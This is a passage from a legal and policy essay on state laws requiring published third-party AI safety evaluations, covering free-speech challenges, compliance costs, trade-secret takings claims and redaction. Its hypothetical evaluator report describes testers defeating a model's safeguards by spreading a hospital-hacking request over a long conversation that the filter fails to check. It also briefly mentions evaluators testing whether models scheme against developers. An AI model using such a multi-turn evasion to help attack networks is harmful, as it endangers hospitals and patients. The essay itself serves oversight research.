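Massachusetts would therefore have to explain how publicity makes anyone safer. A hospital might read that the model defeats defenses like its own and strengthen them. An insurer might charge Larkfield more, or Larkfield might fix its safeguards to avoid another embarrassing report. These effects are plausible, and the emissions studies suggest that disclosure can change what companies do, but nobody appears to have measured them for AI evaluations. Publication could also help attackers by showing them where the safeguards are weak, so the state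 would have to defend its redaction rules too.

Checking developers' claims is a better reason for publication. If Larkfield tells the public that its model is safe and an evaluator finds otherwise, a confidential report won't correct that impression. The Attorney General could use the report to sue Larkfield for a false statement, but a lawsuit wouldn't help with claims that are merely optimistic.

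After the climate ruling, though, a state would need evidence that developers' claims are often misleading. METR criticized Anthropic's statement that AI was speeding up its research by less than "a factor of 2", but this is one example from a company that has invited unusually close scrutiny, and it doesn't show how often other developers exaggerate. Legislators who want to rely on this interest should hold hearings and collect examples from several companies before passing the law.

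A state might also want better information for its own legislators. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, found "systemic opacity" in the AI industry and recommended laws that generate evidence for later policy. But legislators can learn from a confidential report, so this interest alone is a poor reason to make Larkfield publish one. The case for publication is stronger if legislators depend on outside researchers to interpret the reports. *The California Report* also describes the scientific foundations of AI evaluation as immature, which supports Cotra's argument that safety standards can't develop out of public view. Even then, a state agency could publish the reports itself.

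The state should therefore rely mainly on its interests in informing customers and checking public claims, although legislators usually justify these laws by the danger of mass deaths. It has to choose early, because under *Central Hudson* a court considers only the interests the state actually puts forward. If the statute mentions only catastrophe, the state's lawyers will have to defend publication on the interest for which giving a regulator a private copy is the most convincing alternative.

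### The burden of an evaluation every 120 days

In First Amendment cases, "burden" mainly means a burden on speech. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology explains that courts applying *Zauderer* are concerned with requirements that chill protected speech. In the pregnancy-center case, California also required unlicensed centers to disclose in their advertising that they were unlicensed. The Supreme Court objected that a billboard reading "Choose Life" would have had to carry a 29-word notice in as many as 13 languages. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit blocked San Francisco's health warning on soda advertisements because it took up a fifth of each ad, when a smaller warning might have worked.

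A link or a posted file would not interfere with Larkfield's own advertisements. The more serious worry is candor inside the company. If the safety staff know that an evaluator will read their memos and may publicly criticize them, they may write fewer memos or run fewer optional tests. The state could reduce that effect by protecting internal drafts from publication while still letting the evaluator read them.

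Money and staff time also count toward the burden, but most of the expense comes from testing the model, which Larkfield would still have to pay for if a court struck down only the duty to publish. Publication adds the work of reviewing a draft and deciding what to redact.

Neither Illinois nor Massachusetts appears to have published an estimate of what its reviews would cost. Financial audits offer a rough comparison for the annual compliance audit. In 2009 the Securities and Exchange Commission found that companies subject to the full Sarbanes-Oxley rules on internal controls, including an auditor's check, spent an average of about $2.3 million a year to comply. An audit of one safety framework covers much less, so it may well cost less.

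Suppose an evaluation of Larkfield's models takes ten specialists six weeks, and each specialist costs $10,000 a week. One evaluation would cost $600,000, and three a year would cost $1.8 million, or 0.36 percent of revenue for a company just over the $500 million threshold. If the true cost were ten times as high, such a company would spend 3.6 percent of its revenue, which is a serious expense, though the largest developers would hardly notice it.

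Staff time may be harder to find than money. Six weeks of testing, followed by the full 30 days allowed before publication, would take up 72 of every 120 days. During that time, Larkfield's safety staff would be answering an evaluator's questions or checking a draft, on top of an annual audit and their own risk reports. These are largely the same people who repair the safeguards. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that states harmonize their rules to limit such burdens, and Massachusetts could at least accept an Illinois audit in place of its own.

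OpenAI told Ryan that the Massachusetts reviews would slow the release of cybersecurity models that might protect against the attacks legislators fear. The bill doesn't make a release wait for an evaluation, so any delay would come from overstretched staff or from a company's reluctance to launch a product just before an evaluator publishes a report on it.

The state can defend the short cycle by pointing out that an annual report might describe a model Larkfield had already replaced. That justifies evaluating each important new model promptly, but it does little to justify repeating a full evaluation after 120 days in which nothing has changed. A law could require a full evaluation after each major release or improvement, and a brief update otherwise. Readers would learn about as much, and such an obvious alternative would weaken Massachusetts's case under *Central Hudson*.

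### Audited accounts and mine safety records

Since the 1930s, companies listed on American stock exchanges have had to publish financial statements with an outside accountant's opinion. Courts have struck down or limited some newer securities disclosure requirements, including the conflict-minerals statement, but not the basic duty to publish audited accounts.

Investors seem to value mandatory disclosure. In 1964 Congress extended securities disclosure rules to large companies whose shares traded outside the exchanges. Michael Greenstone, Paul Oyer and Annette Vissing-Jorgensen estimated in 2006 that shares in the companies most affected outperformed those of similar, unaffected companies by between 11.5 and 22.1 percent from the time the law was proposed until it took effect. They couldn't determine how much of the gain came at the expense of company insiders.

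A study of mining bears more directly on AI. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required mine owners that report to the Securities and Exchange Commission to include safety violations in their financial reports, although a federal agency already published the same records online. Hans Christensen and colleagues reported in 2017 that safety citations and injuries then fell by more than a tenth at those companies' mines, compared with mines whose owners didn't have to file such reports. They also found that productivity fell slightly.

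That result complicates the advice to let the government publish AI evaluations, because it suggests that people pay more attention when a company has to include bad news in its own report. A state could cite it to show that making Larkfield post "12 of 100" achieves something that a government website wouldn't. However, investors who could sell their shares already read mining companies' financial reports, while Larkfield's page of regulatory filings might have hardly any readers.

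### Europe's published platform audits

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor checks whether the company has met its duties under the act, including the duty to assess and reduce "systemic risks" such as the spread of illegal content. If the auditor recommends changes, the company must write a second report that explains what it has done or why it has refused. It must publish both reports within three months of receiving the audit, but may remove confidential material from the public versions. The first large batch of reports appeared in late 2024.

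European courts have so far been tolerant of the act. Amazon challenged its designation as a very large platform, arguing among other things that the duties violated its freedom to conduct a business and its freedom of expression. In November 2025 the EU's General Court accepted that the duties could be costly and interfered with Amazon's freedom to conduct a business, but held that the risks posed by such large platforms justified the interference. An American court wouldn't balance the interests in the same way, so the judgment does little to help Illinois.

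The effects on conduct are harder to judge. The European Commission's €120 million fine against X in December 2025 isn't evidence that publication works, because the Commission opened that investigation in December 2023, before the platforms published their first audits. The fine was for violations that included misleading verification check marks and an inadequate advertising library. The duty to answer the auditor is probably the most useful feature for American legislators to copy, because it makes a company either fix a problem or explain in public why it hasn't. But it would also compel a developer to make a statement in its own words, which an American developer could challenge more easily than a duty to host the audit.

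### New York City's missing hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144 is the closest American precedent for a law that requires an outside test of an AI system and then requires only that the results be published. Since July 2023, employers have been allowed to use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion only if an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of each sex and race. If it selects 50 percent of men and 30 percent of women, the women's "impact ratio" is 0.6. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website, but the law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer with bad results may keep using the tool.

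*Null Compliance*, a 2024 paper by Lucas Wright and colleagues, reports that 155 students checked 391 employers and found that 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted the required notice to applicants. Employers that posted neither weren't necessarily breaking the law, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment, and each employer decides whether its tool does so. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer has no such tool, thinks its tool is exempt or is ignoring the law. Nearly all the posted audits reported ratios above 0.8, a common rule of thumb in discrimination cases, which may mean that employers with worse results found reasons not to publish.

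The city did little to check compliance. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the city's enforcement agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one apparent violation, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 at the same companies. The auditors also made test calls to the city's complaint line, and operators failed to route three-quarters of them to the right agency.

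No court appears to have ruled on a First Amendment challenge to Local Law 144, and an employer has little reason to bring one when it can avoid publication by deciding that its tool isn't covered. The law's survival is therefore almost no evidence of how much required publication courts will tolerate. Experience with the law does suggest that a duty to publish achieves little when companies can decide they are exempt and officials don't check.

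The frontier mandates avoid the first of those mistakes because their coverage depends on computing power and revenue, which are much easier to establish than whether software "substantially assists" a decision. The Massachusetts bill risks repeating the second because it has no express penalty for failing to hire an evaluator.

### Reports that nobody can use

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* that AI disclosure laws tend to fail in three ways. A law may require information that doesn't serve its stated purpose. It may provide no way to check whether companies are telling the truth. Or the information may be accurate but change nothing, because nobody understands it or has the power to act on it. The paper is about training data, and one of its examples is California's AB 2013, the law that xAI is challenging. People can learn from the law's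 summaries that a dataset contains personal information, but they can hardly verify this if they see only the finished model.

Critics draw on older objections to disclosure in general. Archon Fung and colleagues studied 18 disclosure policies and found that poor information and loopholes often made them ineffective. Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argued that most people neither understand nor use the large amount of information that such laws produce.

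Developers can turn this criticism into a constitutional argument. If nobody can use a report, publishing it doesn't directly advance any interest, and under *Zauderer* even a small burden may be unjustified. Judge Bernal left that argument open in the xAI case.

Independent evaluations address part of the criticism. The evaluator has seen the model and the internal evidence, so readers don't have to take Larkfield's word for the results. Not everyone has to understand the results, either. Most patients will never read an AI evaluation, but their hospital's security team, an insurer or a journalist might. Patients can rely on these readers much as investors rely on analysts.

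Some reports would still be useless. If Larkfield redacted the test conditions, a hospital couldn't tell whether "12 of 100" applied to a network like its own. If every evaluator used a different definition of failure, nobody could compare Larkfield's model with a competitor's. A legislature could reduce both problems by requiring a short public table for each model on sale, listing the type of attack, the number of attempts and failures, and the safeguards in use. Hospitals could then compare models, the Attorney General could see at once when a table was missing, and the state's lawyers could much more easily tell a judge who would use the information.

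## Trade secrets and takings

If Larkfield loses all its speech arguments and has to publish an evaluator's report describing a training method its competitors would want to copy, it can still demand payment for the method under the Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause, because the Supreme Court has treated trade secrets as property since 1984.

Few companies have argued that a statute takes their trade secrets without compensation. Musser (2026) reports in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* that only one court has ever invalidated an entire statute on that ground. That court, the First Circuit, struck down a law from Massachusetts, the state now considering mandatory AI evaluations.

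### What publication destroys

Under both California and federal law, a trade secret must be valuable because it is secret, and its owner must guard it, as PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, explains in its report on the xAI ruling. Suppose Larkfield discovers that showing a model its training data in a particular order cuts training costs by a third. The discovery qualifies if Larkfield restricts access to it and makes employees sign confidentiality agreements. Larkfield keeps the secret even if it shows the discovery to an evaluator who has signed such an agreement.

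Trade secret law lets a competitor freely use a discovery it makes independently. Patent holders publish their inventions and can still sue copiers for most of the next 20 years, but Larkfield could not sue a competitor for using a method it had read about in a published report. Larkfield would not regain protection if the report were later deleted.

AI companies depend on secrecy more than most companies do. Musser explains that copyright probably doesn't cover a model's weights, because they are produced by a mathematical process rather than a human author. Patents don't cover abstract ideas, which may include new algorithms. Much of the progress in AI comes from better data, management and technical know-how, which are hard to describe in a patent application.

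### Which parts of a report could be secret

Training methods are the clearest case. A competitor could use Larkfield's data-ordering trick the day it read about it.

A computing budget may also be a trade secret, since competitors could learn from it how much they would have to spend to catch up. Larkfield's claim would be weaker if outside researchers had already estimated the figure from its chip purchases and electricity use. Disclosing a broad range would reveal much less than disclosing an exact number.

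The capability scores of an unreleased model are valuable for a while. If competitors learn that Larkfield's next model completed 31 of 40 practice break-ins, they know roughly what Larkfield will soon be selling and may hurry their own launches. After the release, anyone can test the model, so the score is no longer much of a secret. Most states protect such short-lived information, although New York courts still use an older definition of a trade secret that requires continuous use in a business.

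Test prompts often belong to the evaluator, who wrote them and wants to reuse them. Publishing them would let developers train their models on the questions, which would make later scores meaningless. Larkfield couldn't claim compensation for that loss because it would be the evaluator's.

A safeguard's design can be commercially valuable and also dangerous to publish. If a filter blocks requests for hacking help without annoying legitimate customers, competitors would like to copy it and attackers would like to study it. Only the risk of copying supports a property claim, because the Takings Clause compensates Larkfield for what it loses. The risk of an attack on a hospital may be a good reason to keep the design out of the public report, but such an attack isn't a loss of Larkfield's property.

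Known weaknesses are harder to classify. Larkfield could lose customers if people learned that its safeguards failed in 12 of 100 attempts, but competitors can't build anything with that number, and trade-secret law doesn't protect a company from embarrassment. A fuller explanation of the failures might qualify as a trade secret. Trade secrets can include the results of expensive research proving that something doesn't work, according to the official commentary on the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, the model that nearly every state follows. If Larkfield spent a year learning that a popular kind of filter always fails, a competitor could save that year by reading about it. The exact wording that defeated the filter is dangerous even if it has no value to competitors.

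### Pesticide data in *Monsanto*

Pesticide makers must give the Environmental Protection Agency research on their products' health, safety and environmental effects before selling them. In the Supreme Court case *Ruckelshaus v Monsanto* (1984), the chemical company Monsanto argued that the agency was taking its trade secrets by disclosing this research and using it to assess competitors' products.

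The Court relied on *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978), in which the city had stopped the owners of Grand Central Terminal from building an office tower on top of it. Under that case, a court considers how much economic harm a regulation does, whether it upsets the owner's reasonable investment expectations, and the character of the government's action. On the last factor, a physical seizure is more likely to be a taking than a general rule that adjusts everyone's rights.

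In *Monsanto*, the Court based its decision on the secrecy the company could have expected, which depended on when it had submitted its data. Before October 1972 the pesticide law did not address disclosure. The Court held that Monsanto could not have expected secrecy without an express promise, because the public had long worried about pesticides and the government had long regulated them. From 1972 to 1978 the law let companies mark data as trade secrets and forbade the agency to disclose them. Publishing data from those years could therefore be a taking. In 1978 Congress authorized the agency to disclose safety data even if it contained trade secrets. The Court thought that submitting data after that "can hardly be called a taking", because the company knew the terms and got permission to sell its pesticide in return.

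Justice O'Connor disagreed about the years before 1972 in a separate opinion. She wrote that she was "frankly puzzled" that heavy regulation could defeat an expectation of secrecy, since the industry was no less regulated after 1972, when the Court thought the expectation reasonable.

The 1978 law is a good model for AI legislation because it opened safety data to the public but generally kept manufacturing and quality-control processes confidential. A state could similarly publish the result "12 of 100" without disclosing how Larkfield trained the model.

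### Two reports by Larkfield

To see how *Monsanto* applies, suppose a state passes a law in 2027 requiring full, unredacted publication of every evaluation from 2028 on. Larkfield trains a new model in 2028, and the evaluator's report reveals its computing budget.

Larkfield's expectations are weak because it knew the rule before it trained the model. The economic harm may be serious, perhaps $20 million if competitors use the figure to plan their own spending. The character of the law favors the state, since it is a general safety rule and officials seize nothing. Under *Monsanto*, Larkfield's weak expectations would probably decide the case, and it would lose.

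Larkfield's best answer is that Monsanto traded its data for a registration, whereas a state that doesn't license AI models gives Larkfield only permission to keep doing what was already legal.

Suppose Larkfield sends a state agency a confidential account of how it uses an internal model to produce training data, a technique that cost $30 million to develop. The law promises that the agency will never publish the account. Two years later, the legislature repeals the promise and orders the agency to post every old report.

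Larkfield's expectations are strong, as Monsanto's were between 1972 and 1978. The harm is also large, because competitors can copy the technique. The loss isn't total, since Larkfield can keep using it. But if the technique's market value fell from $40 million to $5 million, the claim would be for about $35 million, whatever the technique cost to develop. The legislature's concern for public safety would help the state on the third factor, but the government had a similar purpose in *Monsanto*, and the Court still held that breaking an explicit promise could be a taking. The state would probably have to pay, though it could avoid this by repealing the promise only for future reports.

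The wording of the confidentiality promise would matter. Illinois exempts developers' summaries of internal-use risks from its freedom-of-information law, but the state might argue that an exemption allows officials to refuse a request and doesn't guarantee that they will. In *Monsanto*, the Supreme Court found no guarantee of confidentiality in a federal law that made it a crime for officials to disclose trade secrets without authorization.

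A confidentiality promise from the evaluator supports a takings claim less than one from the state would. If Larkfield's contract with a testing firm forbids publication, the contract helps show that Larkfield took reasonable steps to protect the secret, but it doesn't bind the state, which didn't sign it.

### Cigarette ingredients in Massachusetts

In the 1990s Massachusetts ordered tobacco companies to give the state a list of the ingredients in every brand of cigarettes, snuff and chewing tobacco, by relative amount. According to Tobacco Control Laws' *Philip Morris, Inc. v. Reilly c/w United States Tobacco Co. v. Reilly* (2002), the state could then publish a list if that might reduce risks to public health. The companies sued before the state published any lists.

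The companies won two to one in 2002, but the two judges in the majority gave different reasons. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2004), Judge Torruella, who wrote the lead opinion, and Judge Lipez, who dissented, both used the *Penn Central* factors. Torruella thought publication would defeat the companies' reasonable expectations and do severe economic harm. Judge Selya, the other judge in the majority, relied on what Musser calls the "total wipeout rule", under which a regulation that destroys all of a property's economic value is automatically a taking. He thought publishing a secret recipe destroyed all of its value.

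Torruella also rejected the argument that the companies had made a bargain like Monsanto's, because Massachusetts was only letting them sell a lawful product. That supports Larkfield's answer in the first example. Torruella also wanted stronger evidence of a public benefit before letting a state destroy valuable secrets.

The ruling makes Massachusetts a risky place to require full publication. The First Circuit has been receptive to disclosure laws in speech challenges, as *Rowe* shows, but *Reilly* is probably the best precedent developers have for a property claim. The state's best response is that an ingredient list reveals how to make a product, while an evaluation mostly reports what the finished product does. For decades, the federal government published test results for the tar and nicotine in cigarettes without revealing how companies made the cigarettes.

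### Trade secrets in the Oregon drug case

The Ninth Circuit was much less sympathetic in *Stolfi*, the challenge to Oregon's drug-price reports. Oregon's agency may not publish a trade secret from these reports unless the public interest requires it. By May 2020 drugmakers had claimed 4,865 trade secrets in 1,112 reports, and by the time of the ruling the agency had published none of the claimed secrets. PhRMA argued, and the trial judge agreed, that any use of the public-interest exception would be a taking unless the state paid compensation at the same time.

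The Ninth Circuit reversed in 2025. According to Koh and Bea, the panel applied *Penn Central* instead of the wipeout rule, which the Supreme Court developed for land, and found that none of the *Penn Central* factors helped PhRMA. Drugmakers had dealt with federal regulation since 1906 and should have expected more disclosure. Oregon's trade-secret law had also contained a public-interest exception since 1987. Koh thought the reports closely resembled Monsanto's data after 1978, because a company that valued its secrets more than its Oregon sales could stop selling there.

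PhRMA objected that this was no real choice, citing *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), in which the Supreme Court refused to treat permission to sell raisins as a benefit that could justify taking 47 percent of a grower's crop. Koh replied that the Court had distinguished raisins from hazardous products whose sellers must disclose safety information. A frontier model that can break into a hospital network fits the description of a hazardous product fairly well. Koh also cited a 1919 ruling that let Kansas make a syrup manufacturer reveal what was in its syrup.

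Some of this reasoning applies poorly to AI. The first state laws on frontier models date from 2025, so Larkfield has not worked under close regulation for a century. Judge Bea, who dissented on speech, agreed that the property claim failed, but only because of Oregon's long-standing exception. A state without such an exception couldn't use his argument. PhRMA also asked the court to rule against every possible use of the exception in advance. A developer that waited until officials published a particular method would have a much easier case to prove.

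In its petition, PhRMA also asks the Supreme Court to review this ruling. SCOTUSblog's *PhRMA v. O’Day* (2026) gives the question as whether companies in "highly regulated" industries "categorically lack" reasonable expectations in their trade secrets. Koh didn't go quite that far, since she accepted that expectations would vary with the secret and with how governments had treated similar information before. If the Court took the case and sided with PhRMA, the decision would also weaken the state's position in the first Larkfield example.

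### xAI's claim against AB 2013

xAI's property claim concerns the summaries of training data that California's AB 2013 makes developers post. LawAI, a legal research institute, reports that the company argues both that the law is automatically a taking and that it fails the *Penn Central* test. AB 2013 contains no exception for trade secrets and covers models released since 2022, so developers may have to describe choices they made long before the law existed. That makes the claim stronger than one against a law that applies only to future work.

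xAI told the court that the law "hands competitors a roadmap" to its methods, according to Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*. But the company had posted a short summary of its own the day after it sued, and it described that summary as revealing no trade secrets. It therefore had to show that the law required more and that the additional details were secret.

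A company claiming a trade secret must describe it precisely enough to separate it from what everyone in the field knows, and Judge Bernal thought xAI hadn't done so. PPC Land reports that xAI mostly offered generalities and hypotheticals. In its complaint, xAI conceded that many AI companies' datasets overlap but argued that the differences matter to competition. It never alleged that its own datasets were unique or unusually large, or that it cleaned them in a distinctive way. *Trade Secrets 2026* (Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic, 2026) quotes the judge's conclusion that datasets could "hypothetically" be trade secrets, but that xAI was unlikely to win on "the Complaint as pled".

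The main question remains open, because Bernal didn't hold that training data can never be a trade secret or that California may publish trade secrets without compensation. xAI could return with sealed evidence about a particular dataset. LawAI notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have already published their summaries, which suggests that a developer can comply without revealing much.

The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on November 18, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). The judges could reject the property claim just by agreeing that the company described its secrets too vaguely, which would give other states very little guidance.

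xAI argues in its complaint, as quoted by the National Law Review, that consumers are "far more interested in evaluating how an end-product performs" than in technical details about datasets. That argument could help a state defend evaluations, because an evaluator's report tells consumers how the product performs.

### Compensation or an injunction

Larkfield would have to prove much more to win a property claim than a speech claim. In a speech case, it has to show that the law compels it to speak, and the state then has to justify the law. In a property case, Larkfield has to identify the secret, prove that it is valuable and well guarded, and show that publication would upset a reasonable expectation. Having to publish the figure "12 of 100" can therefore support a speech claim even though no competitor would pay for it.

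The usual remedies also differ. A court that finds a speech violation can order the state to stop enforcing the law. The Takings Clause allows the government to take property if it pays, so the normal remedy is money. In *Monsanto* the Supreme Court refused to block disclosure because the company could seek compensation afterward. The Court confirmed in *Knick v. Township of Scott* (2019) that courts shouldn't stop a taking if the owner can obtain adequate compensation.

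*Reilly* ended in an injunction, which Musser attributes to the Massachusetts law having no way to pay the tobacco companies. Developers suing a state have another difficulty, because states are generally immune from damages claims in federal court. xAI has asked for an injunction and argues that it could never recover its compliance costs from California. In the Oregon case, PhRMA dropped its request for an injunction and sought only a declaration of its rights, which it could use in a later claim for payment.

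A state can reduce the risk of an injunction by setting up a compensation process in advance. Musser recommends arbitration, which settled what one company owed another for its data under the federal pesticide law. Larkfield would then have to put a price on its secret and defend that price before an arbitrator, and the rest of the publication law would stay in force.

Compensation for taking a trade secret could be high. In 2018, Uber gave Waymo shares worth about $245 million to settle claims that it had stolen Waymo's self-driving secrets. Few legislatures would pay that much to publish one AI training method, particularly when customers learn more from the test results. Legislatures would sensibly let the developer withhold the method.

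### How a right to redact weakens the claim

The frontier AI laws in California and Illinois let developers remove trade secrets from the documents they publish, and the Massachusetts bill would too. Larkfield can cut any trade secrets from its audit report and would lose no property by publishing the rest. A claim that such a law always takes trade secrets would therefore almost certainly fail, even if xAI won its challenge to AB 2013.

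A dispute about a particular passage could still raise the takings issue. Suppose Larkfield redacts its computing budget, and the Attorney General decides that the figure isn't a trade secret and threatens a fine. Larkfield would first argue that the statute allows the redaction. It would need the Takings Clause only if a court agreed that the figure was a trade secret but read the statute to require publication anyway.

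If a Massachusetts evaluator published one of Larkfield's trade secrets before the company could object, Larkfield could sue the evaluator for breaking their confidentiality agreement. Larkfield would have a harder time holding the state responsible for a private firm's mistake, unless the law had required the evaluator to publish the secret.

The right to redact is much less useful against the speech objection, because Larkfield can redact its training method and still have to post an outsider's statement that its safeguards failed.

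### What a competitor can infer

Developers' best reply is that a report can reveal a method even when no single line of it is secret. Suppose an evaluator writes that Larkfield's new model completed 31 of 40 practice break-ins, up from 9 six months earlier. On other pages, the evaluator notes that the computing budget barely changed and that the company keeps a large collection of simulated hospital networks for internal use. A competitor's engineers might put these facts together and guess that Larkfield trained the model on simulated break-ins. Someone checking the report line by line would leave all three facts in because each looks harmless on its own.

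Under trade-secret law, a combination of facts can be a secret even if each fact is public. Koh accepted this in *Stolfi* but concluded, in the state's favor, that if officials publish only part of a combination, the rest may keep much of its value. That is true of one report, but competitors could compare successive Massachusetts evaluations with each other and with the Illinois audits, and might piece together a secret that no single report reveals.

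Musser adds that outsiders can reverse-engineer AI systems from fairly limited information. For example, they can train a cheaper model to imitate another model's answers, or test whether a model was trained on particular data. These techniques mostly depend on access to the model itself, which Larkfield already sells to the public, so they are only limited evidence that publishing a report would be dangerous.

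A developer making this argument would have to be more precise than xAI was. Larkfield would need to tell the judge, under seal, what the method is and which published facts reveal it. It could hire independent engineers, show them only the public version and ask them to work out the method. If they succeeded, that would be strong evidence that the published facts reveal the secret. If they produced six equally plausible guesses, the secret would probably be safe.

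Even a successful claim need not stop publication. Larkfield could prevent the inference by cutting the sentence about simulated networks, which customers hardly need, and leaving the scores, though it might prefer to cut the scores instead.

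## Redaction, confidential access and reports to regulators only

A legislature can avoid most trade-secret disputes by keeping sensitive material out of the public report. The American laws on frontier models mostly do this by letting the developer redact it. A law can also let an evaluator read trade secrets under a promise of confidentiality, or send the report to an agency that doesn't publish it. In each case, the public has to rely on someone who has seen information withheld from it.

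### What a developer may cut

California and Illinois use nearly the same redaction clause. The Illinois Senate's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026) lets a developer redact material where "necessary" to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The Massachusetts bill allows redactions on much the same grounds.

None of these laws lets a developer cut a passage merely because it is embarrassing or the developer would rather keep it private. If an auditor reports that a developer's staff complained about a rushed test, the developer has to publish that unless the complaint reveals a trade secret or would help an attacker.

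Public safety is the ground for redaction that a company could most easily stretch. Larkfield could argue that disclosing any detail of its progress would speed up its competitors and so make the industry more dangerous. A court might accept that argument for a powerful training method, but if the court accepted it for every fact about a company's research, very little of the report would remain public.

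California and Illinois also require the developer to describe the "character and justification" of each redaction in the published version, as far as the reason for secrecy allows. Litigants similarly give the other side a list of the privileged documents they withhold. The description is itself compelled speech, but a note such as "two paragraphs on filter design, withheld for public safety" is short and factual and would probably pass the *Zauderer* test.

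The developer must keep the redacted information for five years. Illinois requires developers to keep the full audit report until five years after they stop deploying a frontier model. The Massachusetts Senate's amendment has a similar rule for audits but none for evaluations. Keeping the full copy lets a court later compare it with the redacted version and see whether Larkfield described its redactions honestly.

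A court would still review a redaction only after someone suspected a problem, and in California no outsider routinely reads the full documents. In Illinois, the auditor checks compliance with Section 10, which contains the redaction clause, and may see unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes. The auditor should therefore check whether each redaction was necessary. But Larkfield redacts the audit report after the auditor has finished it, so nobody outside the company would review those redactions until the next audit, a year later. In Massachusetts, the evaluator would review Larkfield's risk report, including its redactions, at least every 120 days.

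### One finding in three versions

Suppose one page of an evaluator's report on Larkfield reads:

> Three professional hackers made 100 attempts to get the model to help them break into a practice hospital network. The network had up-to-date software but no security staff on duty. The safeguards failed in 12 attempts, each of which took most of a day. In nine of the 12, the tester spread the request over a long conversation. The filter missed these because it checks only the latest part of a conversation. Larkfield adopted that design in March over its safety team's written objection, and it cut the filter's running costs by 60 percent. We rate the remaining risk as moderate, while Larkfield rates it as low.

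Larkfield publishes this redacted version:

> Three professional hackers made 100 attempts to get the model to help them break into a practice hospital network. The network had up-to-date software but no security staff on duty. The safeguards failed in 12 attempts, each of which took most of a day. *(Three sentences on the design of a filter are withheld to protect public safety and trade secrets.)* We rate the remaining risk as moderate, while Larkfield rates it as low.

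It also writes its own summary:

> Independent experts made 100 attempts to get past our safeguards against cyberattacks. The safeguards held in 88, and each successful attempt took an expert most of a day. We still rate the risk as low.

Someone with the full page knows that most of the failures had a single cause, which Larkfield could fix. A hospital with the redacted page still knows the count, the test conditions and the disagreement about risk. It can't tell whether the weakness affects the way its own staff use the model, and it doesn't know to watch for long conversations. But an attacker who reads the redacted page doesn't learn how to get past the filter.

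Larkfield also had no good reason to redact the safety team's objection. The objection was in the same sentence as a cost figure that may be a trade secret, and Larkfield removed the whole sentence. The federal Freedom of Information Act addresses this tactic by requiring agencies to release any "reasonably segregable" part of a document. The word "necessary" in the Illinois clause implies the same rule, but a legislature would do better to state it explicitly.

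Someone who reads only the summary doesn't learn that the evaluator disagreed with Larkfield, although every sentence in the summary is true. A summary is a poor choice for the state because the developer's speech objection is strongest against the version that gives the public the least information.

### Reading without copying

Redaction protects secrets from the public, but the evaluator has to see them first. Illinois and Massachusetts both let the developer set security rules for the evaluator's access, such as on-site reading without notes. In Massachusetts the rules must be "reasonable", a word the Illinois clause leaves out.

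The word could matter if Larkfield lets an outsider read 3,000 pages of test logs on a computer in its office but forbids notes. Nobody could reliably check a count of 12 failures from memory. A Massachusetts evaluator could object that the rule is unreasonable, while an Illinois auditor would have to argue that reading without notes isn't really "access". Larkfield could protect its secrets just as well by letting the evaluator take notes that stay on the company's computers.

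Anthropic's agreement with METR is more generous than either statute requires. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees have company equipment, a workspace in Anthropic's offices and access to its internal tools. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company cannot veto what they publish but can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Jurkovic and colleagues worked under older terms that included a veto, which Anthropic did not use.

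OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research (which tests whether models scheme against their developers), Goodfire (which studies what happens inside models) and the nonprofit research lab Transluce. OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask for publication delays. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that it falls short of Altman's pledge but is glad that credible evaluators are getting access at all.

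Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's terms in unusual detail. Transluce's staff get six weeks of access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and may read the models' raw chains of thought. OpenAI sees the report before publication and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce may say publicly which access requests OpenAI refused and whether the restrictions affected its conclusions, but it may not publish any results about internal-only models.

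The Massachusetts bill would require evaluators to report on those models, since it covers a developer's most capable ones. In the climate case, the Ninth Circuit suggested that California could have encouraged voluntary disclosure instead of requiring it. If Massachusetts faced the same argument in court, it could cite Transluce's agreement as evidence that voluntary disclosure leaves out the models that outsiders know least about.

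Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, are better in one respect. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavorable. However, Apollo may not publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. That protects OpenAI from careless remarks and misunderstandings, but it would also help a company keep dissent quiet. If Larkfield's safety team had objected to the new filter in a meeting but not in writing, an evaluator working under these terms might have to leave the objection out. Apollo could at least report that OpenAI had declined to confirm something. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits publicly an essential part of the pilot.

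Delaying publication can often protect a secret while withholding less from readers than a permanent redaction would. Security researchers commonly give a software company about 90 days to repair a flaw before they publish it. An evaluator could likewise hold back its explanation of the nine long-conversation failures until Larkfield had fixed the filter. It could also withhold an unreleased model's score until launch, when most of the score's commercial value disappears. But the law would need to set an end date, because otherwise Larkfield could keep asking for more time.

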